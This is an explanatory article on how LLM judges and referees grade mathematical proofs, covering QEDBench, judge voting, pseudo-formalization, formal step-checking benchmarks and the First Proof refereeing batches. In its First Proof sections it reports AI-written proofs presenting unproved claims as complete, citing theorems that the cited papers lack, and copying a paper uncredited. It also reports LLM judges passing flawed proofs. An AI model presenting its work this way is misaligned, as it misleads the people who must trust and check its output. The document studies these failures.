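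On the last part of the question, which built on earlier parts, the assistants agreed with each other on solution quality 93% of the time, but each agreed with the LLM only 33% of the time. The model often found a real mistake and then penalized it more heavily than the assistants did. It also deducted marks for omitting steps that the course allowed students to skip, and sometimes for departing from the instructor's solution. The study covers a single question and a now-obsolete model, but it shows that finding an error and deciding how many marks to deduct for it are separate skills.

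### One proof under two marking schemes

QEDBench contains 272 problems from ten advanced undergraduate and beginning graduate subjects, including complex analysis, combinatorics and graph theory. Each problem has two marking schemes, which assume different readers. Under the course-specific scheme, a proof should use the definitions and methods that a student on the course would know. The expert scheme assumes knowledge common among specialists, so a proof can use standard graduate-level theorems and leave out steps they would find trivial.

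One of the combinatorics problems is about descents, the places in a permutation where a number is followed by a smaller one. The task is to prove that the number of alternating permutations, which go up and down in turn, equals the number of permutations with no descents, minus the number with one, plus the number with two, and so on. For the numbers 1 to 3, this sum is 1 − 4 + 1 = −2. Two alternating permutations begin by going up, 132 and 231, so the claim holds apart from the sign. But for the numbers 1 and 2, the sum is 1 − 1 = 0. The claim as stated fails whenever the count of numbers is even, and under both schemes a complete solution must deal with this.

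Suppose a solver handles the even case correctly and proves the odd case with theorems from representation theory, a branch of advanced algebra. Under the expert scheme, this proof can earn full marks if it is logically complete. Under the course scheme, it gets 0.25 out of 1 if it uses these theorems without deriving or explaining them, because it bypasses the methods the course is meant to teach. The logic is the same, but the schemes differ in which results a proof may assume.

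All 48 human graders had at least taken PhD-level courses, and they marked only problems in their own fields. Two of them marked each problem where possible, and a third settled disagreements. They used the expert scheme, which allows marks of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 and 1. A mark of 0.9 means that the proof has a small oversight, such as a missing edge case, while 0.75 means that it has an isolated error. Gonzalez and colleagues count 0.9 or more as a pass. Full marks also require a proof that "can be followed easily", so the score depends partly on comprehensibility, although it mainly measures validity. None of the descriptions of the lower marks fits a complete but hard-to-read proof.

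The judges hardly responded to the change of scheme. GPT-5.2 Pro's marks correlated with the human marks at 0.69 when it used the expert scheme and 0.67 when it used the course scheme. Gonzalez and colleagues conclude that the model's own standard of correctness overrides instructions to penalize advanced methods. That is plausible, but no human marked the proofs under the course scheme, so it is unclear how many should have lost credit for using advanced theorems.

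### Inflated marks

The seven judges in QEDBench, most of them now a year or more old, also differed in how leniently they graded. Human graders gave the proofs an average of 0.795 out of 1. The models' averages were higher by 0.035 for GPT-5.2 Pro, 0.060 for Gemini 3.0 Pro, 0.083 for Qwen 2.5 Max and 0.106 for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2% of the proofs, compared with 67.7% for the human graders.

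Inflation was much worse in some subjects. In combinatorics, Llama's marks were 0.36 too high on average and Qwen's 0.30 too high. DeepSeek-V3's largest inflation in any subject was 0.20, and Claude Opus 4.5's was 0.18. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3 marked proofs 0.14 too low and Grok 4, from xAI, 0.15 too low. Human experts let proofs omit steps in standard calculations that these judges required, much as the teaching assistants forgave gaps that the course allowed.

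Overall averages can hide such mistakes because errors in opposite directions cancel out. DeepSeek-V3 passed 72.2% of proofs, closer to the human rate than any other judge's. Yet it passed 39.6% of the proofs that humans had failed and failed 12.3% of those they had passed. Per 1,000 proofs, it wrongly passed about 128 and wrongly failed about 83, so its pass rate was only 4.5 percentage points too high even though about a fifth of its decisions were wrong. Llama passed 74.8% of the proofs that humans had failed. Even GPT-5.2 Pro, which matched human marks best overall, passed 38.0% of them.

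Gonzalez and colleagues found that the six-point scale did not cause the judges' generosity, since the most generous judges remained generous when they could answer only pass or fail. When judges also wrote critiques, they often identified a serious flaw and passed the proof anyway. In the course study, a model made the opposite error and overpenalized the flaws it found. In both cases, a list of errors would be more useful to a human grader than the mark, provided the judge can locate the faulty step.

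Favouritism toward related models was also too weak to explain the inflation. After allowing for the quality of each proof and the strictness of each judge, Gonzalez and colleagues found that judges raised the marks of models from their own family by at most 0.033. ProofBench shows a larger effect for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which marked its own proofs 1.42 points out of 7 too high but o3's proofs slightly too low. But that comparison doesn't separate favouritism from Gemini's tendency to overlook the kinds of error it makes.

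### Polished style and invalid proofs

A judge might also pass an invalid proof because it looks professional. Researchers could test this directly by improving the prose and notation of an invalid proof without changing the mathematics, then having the same judge mark both versions. Experiments published in 2026 provide only indirect evidence.

Gonzalez and colleagues measured how densely each QEDBench proof used LaTeX, the typesetting language for mathematical notation, and compared this with the judges' marks. Qwen 2.5 Max and Llama 4 Maverick tended to give denser proofs higher marks, but the correlations were weak (0.17 and 0.16), each accounting for less than 3% of the variation in marks. GPT-5.2 Pro's marks showed no significant correlation with density. This suggests that the notation itself influenced the two more generous judges, rather than that better proofs simply contained more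 of it.

In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026) took 60 answers in mathematics, programming and essay writing, all of them correct. They rewrote the answers with grammatical errors, informal language or phrasing typical of non-native speakers, but kept the content fixed. They then had two older models, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, grade the answers and told them to ignore style. Llama still marked informal essays 1.9 points lower out of 10. In mathematics, the largest average penalty was 0.4 points, and only one of the six comparisons was statistically significant.

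These mathematical answers were short and easy to check. One informal version solved an equation by subtracting 5 from both sides and dividing by 2. Style may matter more in a long proof, where a judge that cannot check every step has to rely on other cues. The experiment also tested whether rough prose lowers the mark of a correct answer, but not whether polished prose raises the mark of a wrong one.

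*ProofVerifier* (2026) includes a more suitable set of test proofs, with 48 for each of 18 problems. They vary in quality and imitate the styles of online forums, textbooks and research articles. Forum proofs are often shorter and rely more on the reader's knowledge, so changing the style can also affect which steps are missing. A fair test would require checking that each rewritten proof is exactly as valid as the original.

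### Voting to avoid false passes

Researchers can reduce false passes by requiring several judges to agree. Grayzel tested this on 1,000 expert-marked olympiad proofs, counting a mark of 6 or 7 as a pass. The judges saw a reference solution but no problem-specific marking scheme.

On a sample of 200 proofs, the inexpensive open model GPT-OSS-120B matched the human decision 87.5% of the time, Claude Opus 4.7 85.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 84.0%. These differences are too small to rank the models. The figures also overstate how well the models grade, because a judge that failed every proof would have matched the human decision on 71.5% of them.

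Grayzel then combined the verdicts of three inexpensive models on all 1,000 proofs. A majority vote passed about 418, of which human graders had failed about 107. Requiring a unanimous vote cut these false passes to about 45, which was still about one in seven of the proofs passed. It also raised the number of good proofs rejected from about 30 to 76.

Two benchmarks of research problems in theoretical computer science use voting to decide which proofs count as correct. *TCS-BENCH* (2026) has Gemini 3.1 Flash grade each proof four times with a reference proof and requires at least three passes. *TCSAlgBench* (2026) has GPT-5.5 grade each proof three times without a reference proof and requires two passes. Grayzel's results don't cover judging without a reference, and the problems in both benchmarks are very different from olympiad problems.

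One TCSAlgBench researcher checked ten of the accepted proofs and found all ten correct. This is encouraging, but if one accepted proof in ten were invalid, a random sample of ten would contain no invalid proofs about 35% of the time. Checking only accepted proofs also doesn't show how many valid ones the voters rejected.

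## Pseudo-formalization: checking a proof step by step

The judges in QEDBench often identified a serious flaw in a proof but passed the proof anyway. Another kind of grader judges each step separately and uses those judgments to reach a verdict on the whole proof. It can also check parts of coherence by comparing what a step uses with what earlier steps established.

### Earlier measures of single steps

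Researchers have scored individual reasoning steps for several years. *Markovian ODE-guided scoring can assess the quality of offline reasoning traces* (2026) describes two measures from 2023. ROSCOE scores several qualities separately, including logical validity and linguistic coherence, but its coherence score mostly reflects how fluent the sentences are. ReCEval scores whether each step is correct and whether it adds new information that helps solve the problem. ProcessBench, from 2024, tests whether a model can find the first error in a solution, using solutions in which people have marked the errors.

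PRMBench, a 2025 benchmark, has separate categories for steps that contradict each other and steps that lack a necessary condition. Lee and Hockenmaier count contradictions as failures of validity and missing conditions as failures of coherence. They found that models good at detecting one kind of error were usually good at detecting the other. They note, however, that coherence lacks an objective measure.

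*TRACE* (2026) also scores validity and coherence separately, then combines them with a weight of 0.7 on validity. A model labels each sentence by its role in the argument, such as claim, data or backing. The validity score depends on these labels, and the coherence score depends on how one labelled sentence leads to the next. A false claim can therefore score as well as a true one with the same label. *TRACE* measures whether a text has the form of an argument, and even the student's check of six values of n³ − n had that form.

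### Six steps and three faults

A dependency graph shows which steps of a proof rely on which others. Take this proof that 24 divides n³ − n for every odd integer n:

1. n³ − n = (n − 1)n(n + 1).
2. One of these three factors is a multiple of 3, so 3 divides n³ − n. (Uses step 1.)
3. Since n is odd, n − 1 and n + 1 are consecutive even numbers. (Uses the premise.)
4. One of these even numbers is a multiple of 4, so 8 divides (n − 1)(n + 1). (Uses step 3.)
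5. Therefore 8 divides n³ − n. (Uses steps 1 and 4.)
6. Since 3 and 8 have no common factor, 24 divides n³ − n. (Uses steps 2 and 5.)

In the graph, an arrow runs from each step to every step that uses it:

```
n odd → 3 → 4 → 5 → 6
                ↑   ↑
            1 ──┘   │
            └─→ 2 ──┘
```

*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) draws formal proofs this way and uses the longest path to measure the depth of the reasoning. Here the longest path has four arrows, from the premise through steps 3, 4 and 5 to step 6.

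Now suppose the theorem is stated for every integer n, without the premise that n is odd, and step 3 reads "If n is odd, n − 1 and n + 1 are consecutive even numbers". Step 3 is still true, and step 4 still follows from its conclusion. But the proof never shows that n is odd, and the theorem is false, since n³ − n is only 6 when n = 2. To catch this error, a checker has to confirm that the conditions of an earlier result hold wherever a later step uses that result.

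A circular citation can also consist entirely of correct inferences. Suppose step 4 cites step 6, which states that 24 divides n³ − n. Then 8 also divides n³ − n, and because n is odd, 8 must divide (n − 1)(n + 1). This inference is correct, but step 6 relies on step 5, which relies on step 4, so the argument assumes what it is meant to prove. The graph now has a loop from 4 to 5 to 6 and back to 4, which a simple program can find without checking any of the mathematics.

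Finally, suppose the proof reuses n with a different meaning in step 4, where the two even numbers become 2n and 2n + 2. Step 4 is correct on its own, since n(n + 1) is even and 8 therefore divides the product, 4n(n + 1). But n no longer means what it did in step 1, so the result is not about (n − 1)(n + 1) and step 5 does not follow as written. Setting n − 1 = 2m and using m in step 4 would repair the proof.

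A checker that judged each step in isolation, accepting whatever the step cites without checking it, would miss all three faults. It would catch only errors inside a step, such as a wrong factorization in step 1.

However, a graph can't capture every aspect of coherence. Lee and Hockenmaier point out that shuffling the steps of a coherent solution can make it incoherent. The shuffled proof has the same graph as the original because each step still depends on the same steps.

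### Dividing a proof into modules

In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) have an LLM rewrite a proof as a set of modules before checking it. Each module contains premises, a conclusion and its proof, all in ordinary mathematical language. The format is based on the precision and modular structure of a formal proof but doesn't require translation into Lean.

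A dependency graph records which modules cite which others, and it cannot contain loops. A second structure records which modules inherit definitions and assumptions from a larger module. In the proof above, the theorem could state once that n is odd, and the modules inside it could use this without repeating it.

The model then checks one module at a time. For each module, it receives the conclusion, the proof and all the premises, including inherited ones. It also receives the premises and conclusions of any cited modules, but not their proofs. It assumes that the cited conclusions are true, but has to confirm that their premises hold and that their terms have the same meaning in both modules. This is enough to expose the missing premise and the changed meaning of n, provided the rewrite preserves both errors.

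Pseudo-formalization divides the proof into modules because LLMs tend to perform worse as their input gets longer. Suppose no module is longer than L characters and none inherits premises from more than D levels above it. Checking a module then requires the module itself, up to D sets of inherited premises, and the statements of at most L cited modules, since each citation is at least one character long. The input for each check is therefore on the order of L(L + D + 1) characters, however many modules the proof has.

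One AI-written solution to Problem 6 of the 2024 IMO proved that a set S could not contain both d and −d. A later lemma took this to mean that all nonzero members of S had the same sign. That doesn't follow, as the set {1, −2} shows. The pseudo-formal rewrite put the earlier result next to the lemma that misused it, and the checker flagged the error.

### From local errors to a verdict

If every module is valid and the graph has no loops, the whole proof is valid. In practice, the checker also raises false alarms, and these accumulate. If it wrongly rejected 2% of sound modules, and these mistakes were independent, a sound proof with ten modules would fail 18% of the time:

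> 1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.18

Barkallah and colleagues therefore add a calibrator, another call to the LLM that compares the reported errors with the original proof. It discards minor objections and errors that appear only in the rewrite. Users can set how strict it is, since an author preparing a paper may want to know about small errors that a grader would ignore.

The system can repeat the process several times and reject the proof if any run finds an error. As with unanimous voting among judges, this passes fewer flawed proofs but rejects more sound ones.

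The system depended on its calibrator. When the researchers told the calibrator to accept every reported error, the system did worse than a model that simply read the whole proof and marked its steps.

The calibrator also has to identify the later steps that depend on an error. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark of AI-written solutions to competition problems, labels a step as wrong if it contains a mistake or relies on an earlier one. Each module is checked on the assumption that the results it cites are true, so a step that rests on a false lemma can pass.

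### Results against direct judging

Barkallah and colleagues tested the method on Hard2Verify's 200 solutions, which contain 1,860 labelled steps. They compared it with direct judging, in which a model reads a whole solution and marks each step right or wrong. Both methods used GPT-5.4 mini throughout.

After eight runs, both methods had found about 90% of the wrong steps, but pseudo-formalization wrongly flagged 28% fewer steps per proof. When the task was only to decide whether a solution contained any error, it found more of the flawed solutions, though its rejections were not always more accurate.

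The improvement came at least partly from rewriting the proof, not simply from making more calls to the model. When the model judged each original step in a separate call, with the whole solution in view, it took six runs, or about 56 calls per solution, to find as many wrong steps as direct judging found in one call. Results were worse still when the model received only the problem and a single step. Giving the model the rewritten proof and asking for all the errors in one call worked better than direct judging.

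One run of the method on a Hard2Verify solution cost about 17 cents, roughly the price of eight direct judgments at 2 cents each. But Barkallah and colleagues found that extra runs of direct judging did not match the method's balance between errors found and false alarms.

Research papers were much harder. The team collected 100 papers with 109 errors that their authors had later disclosed. Pseudo-formalization found more of these errors than direct judging and raised fewer false alarms, but even after eight runs both methods missed roughly 40%. Some of the apparent false alarms may have been real errors that the authors had not mentioned. The labels marked only where each error was, so a checker could get credit for criticizing the right lemma for the wrong reason.

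### FirstProofGradingBench

Barkallah and colleagues built a second benchmark, FirstProofGradingBench, to test whether a checker finds the actual error. They built it from referees' reports from First Proof, a project in which mathematicians review AI-written proofs of research problems.

The team started with 39 solutions by four AI systems. They left out one system because its proofs contained so many errors, and kept only solutions that all the referees considered either essentially flawless or in need of major revision. This left 16 proofs, 13 of them flawed.

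GPT-5.5 combined the referees' comments into a list of 24 distinct errors, each with an exact quotation from the proof and a description of the problem. One proof defines a technical object incorrectly. Another states, without calculation or argument, that a transformation reverses a relation.

GPT-5.5 also decides whether an error reported by a checker matches one on the list. It first identifies the essential defect in the error the referees reported, such as a condition that doesn't hold or a cited theorem that doesn't exist, and then decides whether the checker found the same defect. If the true error were the circular citation in the example above, "step 4 relies on step 6, which relies on step 4" would count as a match, but "step 4 is unclear" would not. A report that matches nothing on the list counts as a false alarm.

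The checkers also used GPT-5.5, this time with web search and instructions to verify every cited theorem. The table shows the results of a single run:

| Method | Referees' errors found | Reported errors that were genuine |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-formalization | 66% | 77% |
| Direct judging | 54% | 76% |

More runs raised the share of errors found to 71% for pseudo-formalization but made almost no difference to direct judging.

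This is weak evidence for the new method, because 12 percentage points is only about three of the 24 errors. Some of the matches may also be wrong. When the researchers checked eight of the matches credited to pseudo-formalization, they agreed with only six. If a quarter of all its matches were wrong, it would have found about 50% of the errors, which is below the score for direct judging. Some of direct judging's matches may be wrong too, but the researchers did not check those. The precision figures are also accurate only if the referees found every error. The benchmark has only three correct proofs, too few to estimate reliably how often either method rejects a correct one.

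### How reliably models check formal steps

A modular grader depends on how well the model can judge small inferences. Arkoudas and Batzoglou tested this ability with proofs in a minimal formal language whose rules fit in a short prompt. The proofs use only propositional logic, which covers reasoning with "and", "or", "not" and "if". A program can check them exactly, so the test needs no human graders.

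The proof-checking task contains 300 proofs, half of them correct, with an average length of 31 lines. A model has to decide whether each proof is correct and, if it isn't, identify the first error. The researchers also calculated how often the model's yes/no verdict was right, regardless of the error it reported. They tested 24 models, including these eight:

| Model | Verdict and first error | Verdict only |
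|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 97% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92% | 95% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 92% | 94% |
| o3 | 82% | 92% |
| o4-mini | 79% | 87% |
| GPT-4.1 | 47% | 64% |
| GPT-4o | 23% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 23% | 46% |

The 24 models averaged 65% on the full task, and seven scored at least 89%. The weak models scored much higher under yes/no marking. GPT-4o's 51% is about chance level, while DeepSeek-V3 rejected 291 of the 300 proofs.

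Strong results on short proofs did not carry over to long ones. The researchers gave four of the best models 50 proofs of 720 to 987 lines, with many assumptions nested inside others. Nine of the proofs each contained one planted error. When asked whether each proof was correct, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 69%, GPT-5.2 66%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 52% and GPT-5.4 48%. Calling every proof correct would have scored 82%. All four models are now out of date, but the drop supports the case for giving a checker short modules.

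Short modules don't guarantee consistent verdicts, though. GPT-5 objected when a proof went directly from "not (not-A and C)" to "A or not-C", because the rules required a separate step to remove the double negation. In another proof it accepted an inference of the same form. Arkoudas and Batzoglou found similar inconsistencies in every model they tested. Models also often made faulty inferences in their proofs that they rejected when shown them in isolation. A separate check can therefore catch mistakes that a model makes while writing, but one check may not be enough.

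### When the rewrite changes the proof

The rewrite is the weakest point of pseudo-formalization. Like a translation into Lean, it can repair a flawed proof or introduce an error into a sound one. The calibrator can discard an error that isn't in the original, but a repair is harder to catch because the checker finds no error in the repaired module.

The instructions for the rewrite prohibit repairs and new arguments, but they also require each variable to have one clear meaning within a statement and each step to come after the results it uses. These requirements conflict when the original proof is incoherent. In the example where n changes meaning, the model could satisfy the format by writing m instead of n in step 4. The modules would then be valid even though the original text is muddled.

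A format that forbids loops cannot represent the circular proof faithfully. If the model deleted the reference to step 6, step 4 would lack a justification and the checker could flag the gap. If the model instead replaced the reference with the correct argument about consecutive even numbers, the error would disappear.

To guard against such changes, Barkallah and colleagues have the LLM compare each module with the original and look for altered claims, missing or added arguments, and changes in notation. If the LLM finds a discrepancy, the system tries again. On Hard2Verify, it makes at most three attempts, then proceeds even if the last attempt still has known discrepancies.

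Removing this comparison worsened results on Hard2Verify only slightly and cut the cost by roughly a quarter. Serious distortions may therefore be uncommon in olympiad proofs, or the calibrator may catch most of them. But the experiment doesn't show how many errors the rewrites repaired. A direct test would be to plant known faults in sound proofs, including circular citations and changes of meaning, and count how many remain after the rewriting.

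For FirstProofGradingBench, the researchers made the instructions stricter, so that a step asserted without justification in the original must also be unjustified in the rewrite. An additional check compares the full rewrite with the full original for missing or altered content. However, the system rewrites each proof only once and uses that version in every run, so repeated runs cannot recover an error that the rewrite removed. The calibrator for this benchmark is also not allowed to report errors that the module checks missed, although it could on Hard2Verify.

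The two versions also treat incoherence differently. On Hard2Verify, the checker must reject a module if a term changes meaning, without guessing what the writer intended. On FirstProofGradingBench, it should accept any consistent reading that makes the argument work. The proof with two meanings of n could fail under the first rule and pass under the second, even if the rewrite left it unchanged.

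Neither version scores coherence separately. A record of the symbols the model had to rename and the steps it had to move could provide a rough measure. Barkallah and colleagues suggest training models to write proofs as modules from the start, which would make the rewrite unnecessary.

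## First Proof: separate marks for correctness and exposition

First Proof tests AI systems on problems whose solutions mathematicians have found but not yet published, so a system cannot simply repeat a proof from its training data. The mathematicians Mohammed Abouzaid, Nikhil Srivastava, Rachel Ward and Lauren Williams lead the project, and its referees' reports supplied the errors for FirstProofGradingBench. First Proof ran three batches of problems in 2026 and changed the marking each time. Referees gave separate marks for correctness and exposition (how clearly a proof is written) only in the third batch.

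### A first batch without grades

In February, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) posted ten questions from their own research as *First Proof* and kept the answers encrypted for a short time. For a week, anyone could try the questions with any AI system. The organizers set no rules for taking part and did not grade the solutions, which participants discussed on a message board.

Some solutions were nearly impossible to vet for correctness, according to an article from Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences. A proof that nobody can check is of little use to other mathematicians, even if it is valid. It was also sometimes hard to tell how much of the work an AI system had done without a mathematician's guidance. For the next batch, the organizers ran the AI systems themselves and recruited referees.

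### Thirty referees and four ratings

*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) collects ten problems from different fields, each with a human proof of at most eight pages. The contributors first tried their problems on several leading models with a 30-minute limit, and no model solved any of them. In the test, each AI system had 24 hours and one attempt, with no human help. *Nature* described the test as the first to combine research-level questions, problems absent from the training data and formal grading by mathematicians.

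One of the four systems was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which received one prompt per problem. The other three were harnesses, programs that call a model many times to work on a problem and check the results. ProofCouncil, from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, and a harness from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) both relied mainly on GPT-5.5 Pro. Princeton's harness, Momus, used Gemini 3.1 Pro.

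The systems produced 39 solutions. The fortieth is missing because errors in OpenAI's service stopped ProofCouncil from answering Problem 6. The organizers replaced the systems' names with random animal names, such as Ocelot and Badger, and recruited 30 referees, three for each problem. Two or three of them read each solution. The referees gave most weight to correctness and also commented on novelty, exposition and citations. From their reports, the editors gave each solution one of four ratings:

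- *Essentially flawless*: any disagreements are about style.
- *Minor revisions*: there are a few errors, which are easy to correct.
- *Major revisions*: the proof has a flaw that would take significant work to repair.
- *Reject*: the strategy is not clearly salvageable.

The first two ratings counted as a pass. Referees who were unsure whether a gap was minor or major had to consider whether they would trust a specialist's correction without seeing it. If so, the gap was minor. The organizers also told referees to give a correct and comprehensible solution at least a rating of minor revisions, however bad its exposition or citations.

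| System | Essentially flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Reject | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
| UCLA harness | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
| Momus | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | $1,014 |

Of the 39 solutions, 17 passed, and seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution. ProofCouncil solved Problem 5, about a heat equation with random noise, with a new approach that impressed the referees and gave a slightly stronger intermediate result than the human proof. No system made substantial progress on Problem 4. Momus might have scored higher without a technical fault that, according to its team, corrupted at least four of its calls to the model.

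An incomplete answer could still pass. Problem 3 concerns a weighted average of independent variables, each equal to 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The task is to find the values of p for which the probability that the average is at least p is always at least p. ProofCouncil proved that this holds when p is 1/k for a whole number k, or 2/k for a whole number k of at least 6. It also found counterexamples for every p between 1/3 and 1 except 1/2. Many values below 1/3 remained open, but all three referees recommended minor revisions. The contributors' own proof was also partial, covering values of p up to 10⁻⁴⁶.

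### Detail in the wrong places

Referees repeatedly complained in their reports that the AI solutions tended to work through routine parts in great detail and gloss over the most difficult steps. Some solutions asserted that a key claim followed from "standard arguments", while others cited papers that did not contain the claimed result.

The UCLA harness's solution to Problem 9 passed, but it needlessly explained that (d − 1) − b = d − b − 1. ChatGPT's solution to Problem 5 had a much more serious fault. It had to show that a random process has at most one stable long-run distribution. It correctly proved the easier part, existence. For uniqueness, it labelled the decisive condition the "key point" but relied on a misquoted theorem to establish it. The theorem gives the condition only almost everywhere, which in probability theory allows exceptions, but the argument needed it everywhere.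 The referees thought a non-expert would find this error hard to isolate.

ChatGPT's solution to Problem 4 skipped the whole difficulty. It deduced the result in a few lines from a theorem that matched the one it had to prove. It attributed that theorem to an earlier paper by the problem's author, Larry Guth, but the paper contains no such theorem.

The amount of detail in a proof is therefore a poor guide to its validity. A marker who counted correct steps would have given some of the rejected solutions high scores, because most of their steps were correct and easy.

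The same habit makes valid proofs harder to read. All four solutions to Problem 7 correctly disproved a statement in topology with a counterexample. They explained standard facts at greater length than a topologist would need, but didn't give some of the less standard arguments in the same detail. None included a figure, though mathematicians in the field would expect one.

### Correct but hard to read, and clear but wrong

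Several solutions would have received very different marks for mathematics and for writing:

| Solution | Mathematics | Writing | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCLA harness, Problem 6 | Correct and complete | Unmotivated and hard to check | Essentially flawless |
| UCLA harness, Problem 7 | Correct | Far too long, with a key term undefined | Minor revisions |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, Problem 1 | Correct | Good, but with important citations missing | Minor revisions |
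| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, Problem 8 | Crucial step missing | Generally lucid | Reject |

Problem 6 is about lattices, which are regular arrays of points that can be added like vectors. A nonzero point is irreducible if it is not the sum of two nonzero points a and b whose dot product a · b is zero or more. In the grid of whole-number coordinates, (1, 0) is irreducible, but (1, 1) is reducible because it is the sum of (1, 0) and (0, 1), whose dot product is 0. The task was to prove that, in lattices built from a certain kind of tree, at least one of the tree's vertices is irreducible. Joshua Greene and Duncan McCoy, who contributed the problem, had taken four to five months to prove this.

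Two systems solved it, and both solutions received the highest rating. But one referee found the UCLA harness's proof "quite difficult to check line-by-line" because its technical arguments were interleaved and unmotivated. ChatGPT's proof followed the same general strategy as the human one, but "with the conceptual underpinnings stripped out". As with the table of remainders for n³ − n, a reader can confirm each step of ChatGPT's proof and still not see why the result holds.

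Problem 8 asks whether a symmetry of one mathematical structure extends to a larger structure that contains it, and the answer is yes. Before the test, the contributors had estimated that a good AI system had a 60–70% chance of working out the answer and constructing the extension, but only a 40–50% chance of clearly verifying that the construction works. All the referees rejected ChatGPT's solution. It was readable and covered easy material at length, but at the most crucial step it had only a vague paragraph that appealed to standard arguments and cited important works irrelevant to the claim.

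The single rating couldn't reflect these differences. The proof of Problem 6 that was hard to check scored higher than ChatGPT's well-written proof of Problem 1. "Minor revisions" could mean a small mathematical error, poor writing or missing credit. For example, ProofCouncil's solution to Problem 2 followed a paper by Richard Schwartz without citing it, in places line by line and with the same labels. A journal would probably have rejected a human author's paper for this, but ProofCouncil received minor revisions because the mathematics was sound.

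Even with separate marks, referees can judge correctness only if a proof is clear enough to follow. In the UCLA harness's attempt at Problem 8, they found "major gaps and/or incomprehensible explanations" in two lemmas. The organizers protected badly written proofs only if they were comprehensible, and this solution received a verdict of major revisions.

### Three marks in the third batch

For the October batch, about 30 referees again read anonymized solutions, but this time they scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately (First Proof, *Third Batch Benchmark*, 2026). Attribution means crediting the existing work a solution relies on.

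*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that two or three referees marked each solution on a scale from −1 to 1. A solution counted as correct if its average correctness mark was at least 0.5. Marks of 1, 1 and 0 would pass, with an average of about 0.67. But one referee who considered a proof entirely wrong could outweigh two who gave it full marks, because 1, 1 and −1 average about 0.33.

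Wrong proofs received negative marks. Blank answers scored zero, as did partial results that the system acknowledged as partial (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026, *From Solvers to Research*).

First Proof tested five systems. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra again worked from a prompt alone, and a new version of ProofCouncil used Astra and several other models. The three new systems were Siege, Anthropic's harness for Claude Opus 5.5; MerLean, which used two OpenAI models; and Humanize, which used the open-weight model Kimi K3.

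ProofCouncil passed nine of the ten problems and GPT-6 Astra passed seven. Siege and MerLean came next, one with four passes and the other with three. Humanize passed none, and every solution it submitted contained major errors. Each problem was solved by at least one system.

The marks for attribution and exposition were much weaker. In its press release, First Proof (2026) reported that only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions had adequate citations, so at least three of the model's seven correct solutions failed to credit earlier work properly. ProofCouncil had adequate citations in seven solutions, so its extra calls to the models may have helped with attribution as well as correctness. Those calls made its run much more expensive, at $1,888 compared with $36 for GPT-6 Astra.

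ProofCouncil received full exposition marks on only four problems, so at least five of its nine correct solutions could have been written more clearly. A third of its responses, or about three, had negative average scores for exposition. At least two of these were correct, since it failed only one problem on correctness. ProofCouncil, the strongest system in the test, could usually find a valid proof of a new result, but it was much less reliable at writing one that specialists considered clear.

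### The cost of reading a wrong proof

The rules of the second batch did not penalize a system for submitting a wrong proof. On Problem 5, the UCLA harness listed conditions that would give the result and acknowledged that it had not established any of them. ChatGPT presented its proof as complete, and the misquoted theorem obscured the difficulty. Both solutions were rated "reject", although only the UCLA harness had shown the referees where its proof failed.

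First Proof introduced negative marking to encourage systems to give no answer instead of a wrong one. If a valid proof scores 1, a wrong one −1 and a blank answer 0, a system with a 30% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 if it submits its proof, so it does better by leaving the answer blank. Submitting raises the expected score only if the chance of success is above one half. If a wrong proof scored 0, submitting would raise the expected score even with a 1% chance of success.

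A wrong proof is penalized, and so counts as worse than none, because someone has to read it. The survey by Jiang and colleagues also stresses this burden. In the second batch, 30 referees met for two days, which provided up to 60 days of expert time for 39 solutions, or roughly a day and a half each. If every solution took an equal share, the 19 rejected ones accounted for up to 29 of those days. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, by contrast, produced its solutions for about $12 each.

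Some wrong proofs take much longer to assess than others. Momus's solution to Problem 4 stated two false inequalities on its first page. Both compare measurements of two boxes. Scaling the boxes by a factor c multiplies the left sides by c⁴ and the right sides by c⁵, so an expert can quickly see that the inequalities can't hold at every size. ProofCouncil's solution to Problem 8 was much harder to dismiss. It presented an unproved claim as known, citing one source that covered only a special case and another that was irrelevant. The referees thought the claim was probably true and spent a lot of time considering how to prove it. Under a fixed penalty, both solutions would lose the same number of marks.

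Siege most clearly took the option of not answering. It declined Problems 3, 4, 8, 9 and 10, scoring zero on each, and passed three or four of the five it attempted. Counting passes gives no credit for declining. Suppose two systems each solve four of the ten problems, but the first leaves the remaining six blank and the second gets them wrong. Both have four passes, but if correct answers earned 1, blanks 0 and wrong answers −1, their totals would be 4 and −2. First Proof's headline results count correct answers, so a developer who wants to rank high still has a reason to submit doubtful proofs.

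### Ten problems and changing rules

Ten problems are too few to measure a system's success rate precisely. If they were a random sample of research problems, nine passes would be compatible with a true success rate from about 55% to almost 100%, and seven passes with a rate from about 35% to 93%. The two-problem difference between ProofCouncil and GPT-6 Astra is therefore weak evidence that the harness improves correctness, although Humanize's ten failures clearly separate it from the leaders. The sample is also not random, because the organizers choose problems with short known proofs and, in the second batch, discarded two candidates that turned out to be too close to published results.

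Each solution had two or three referees, so one person's taste can also affect the exposition mark. In the second batch, one referee wanted minor revisions to ProofCouncil's solution to Problem 1 because some statements were hard to understand, while another considered it essentially flawless. On Problem 7, some referees thought ProofCouncil's solution was closest to how a mathematician would write, and others chose ChatGPT's.

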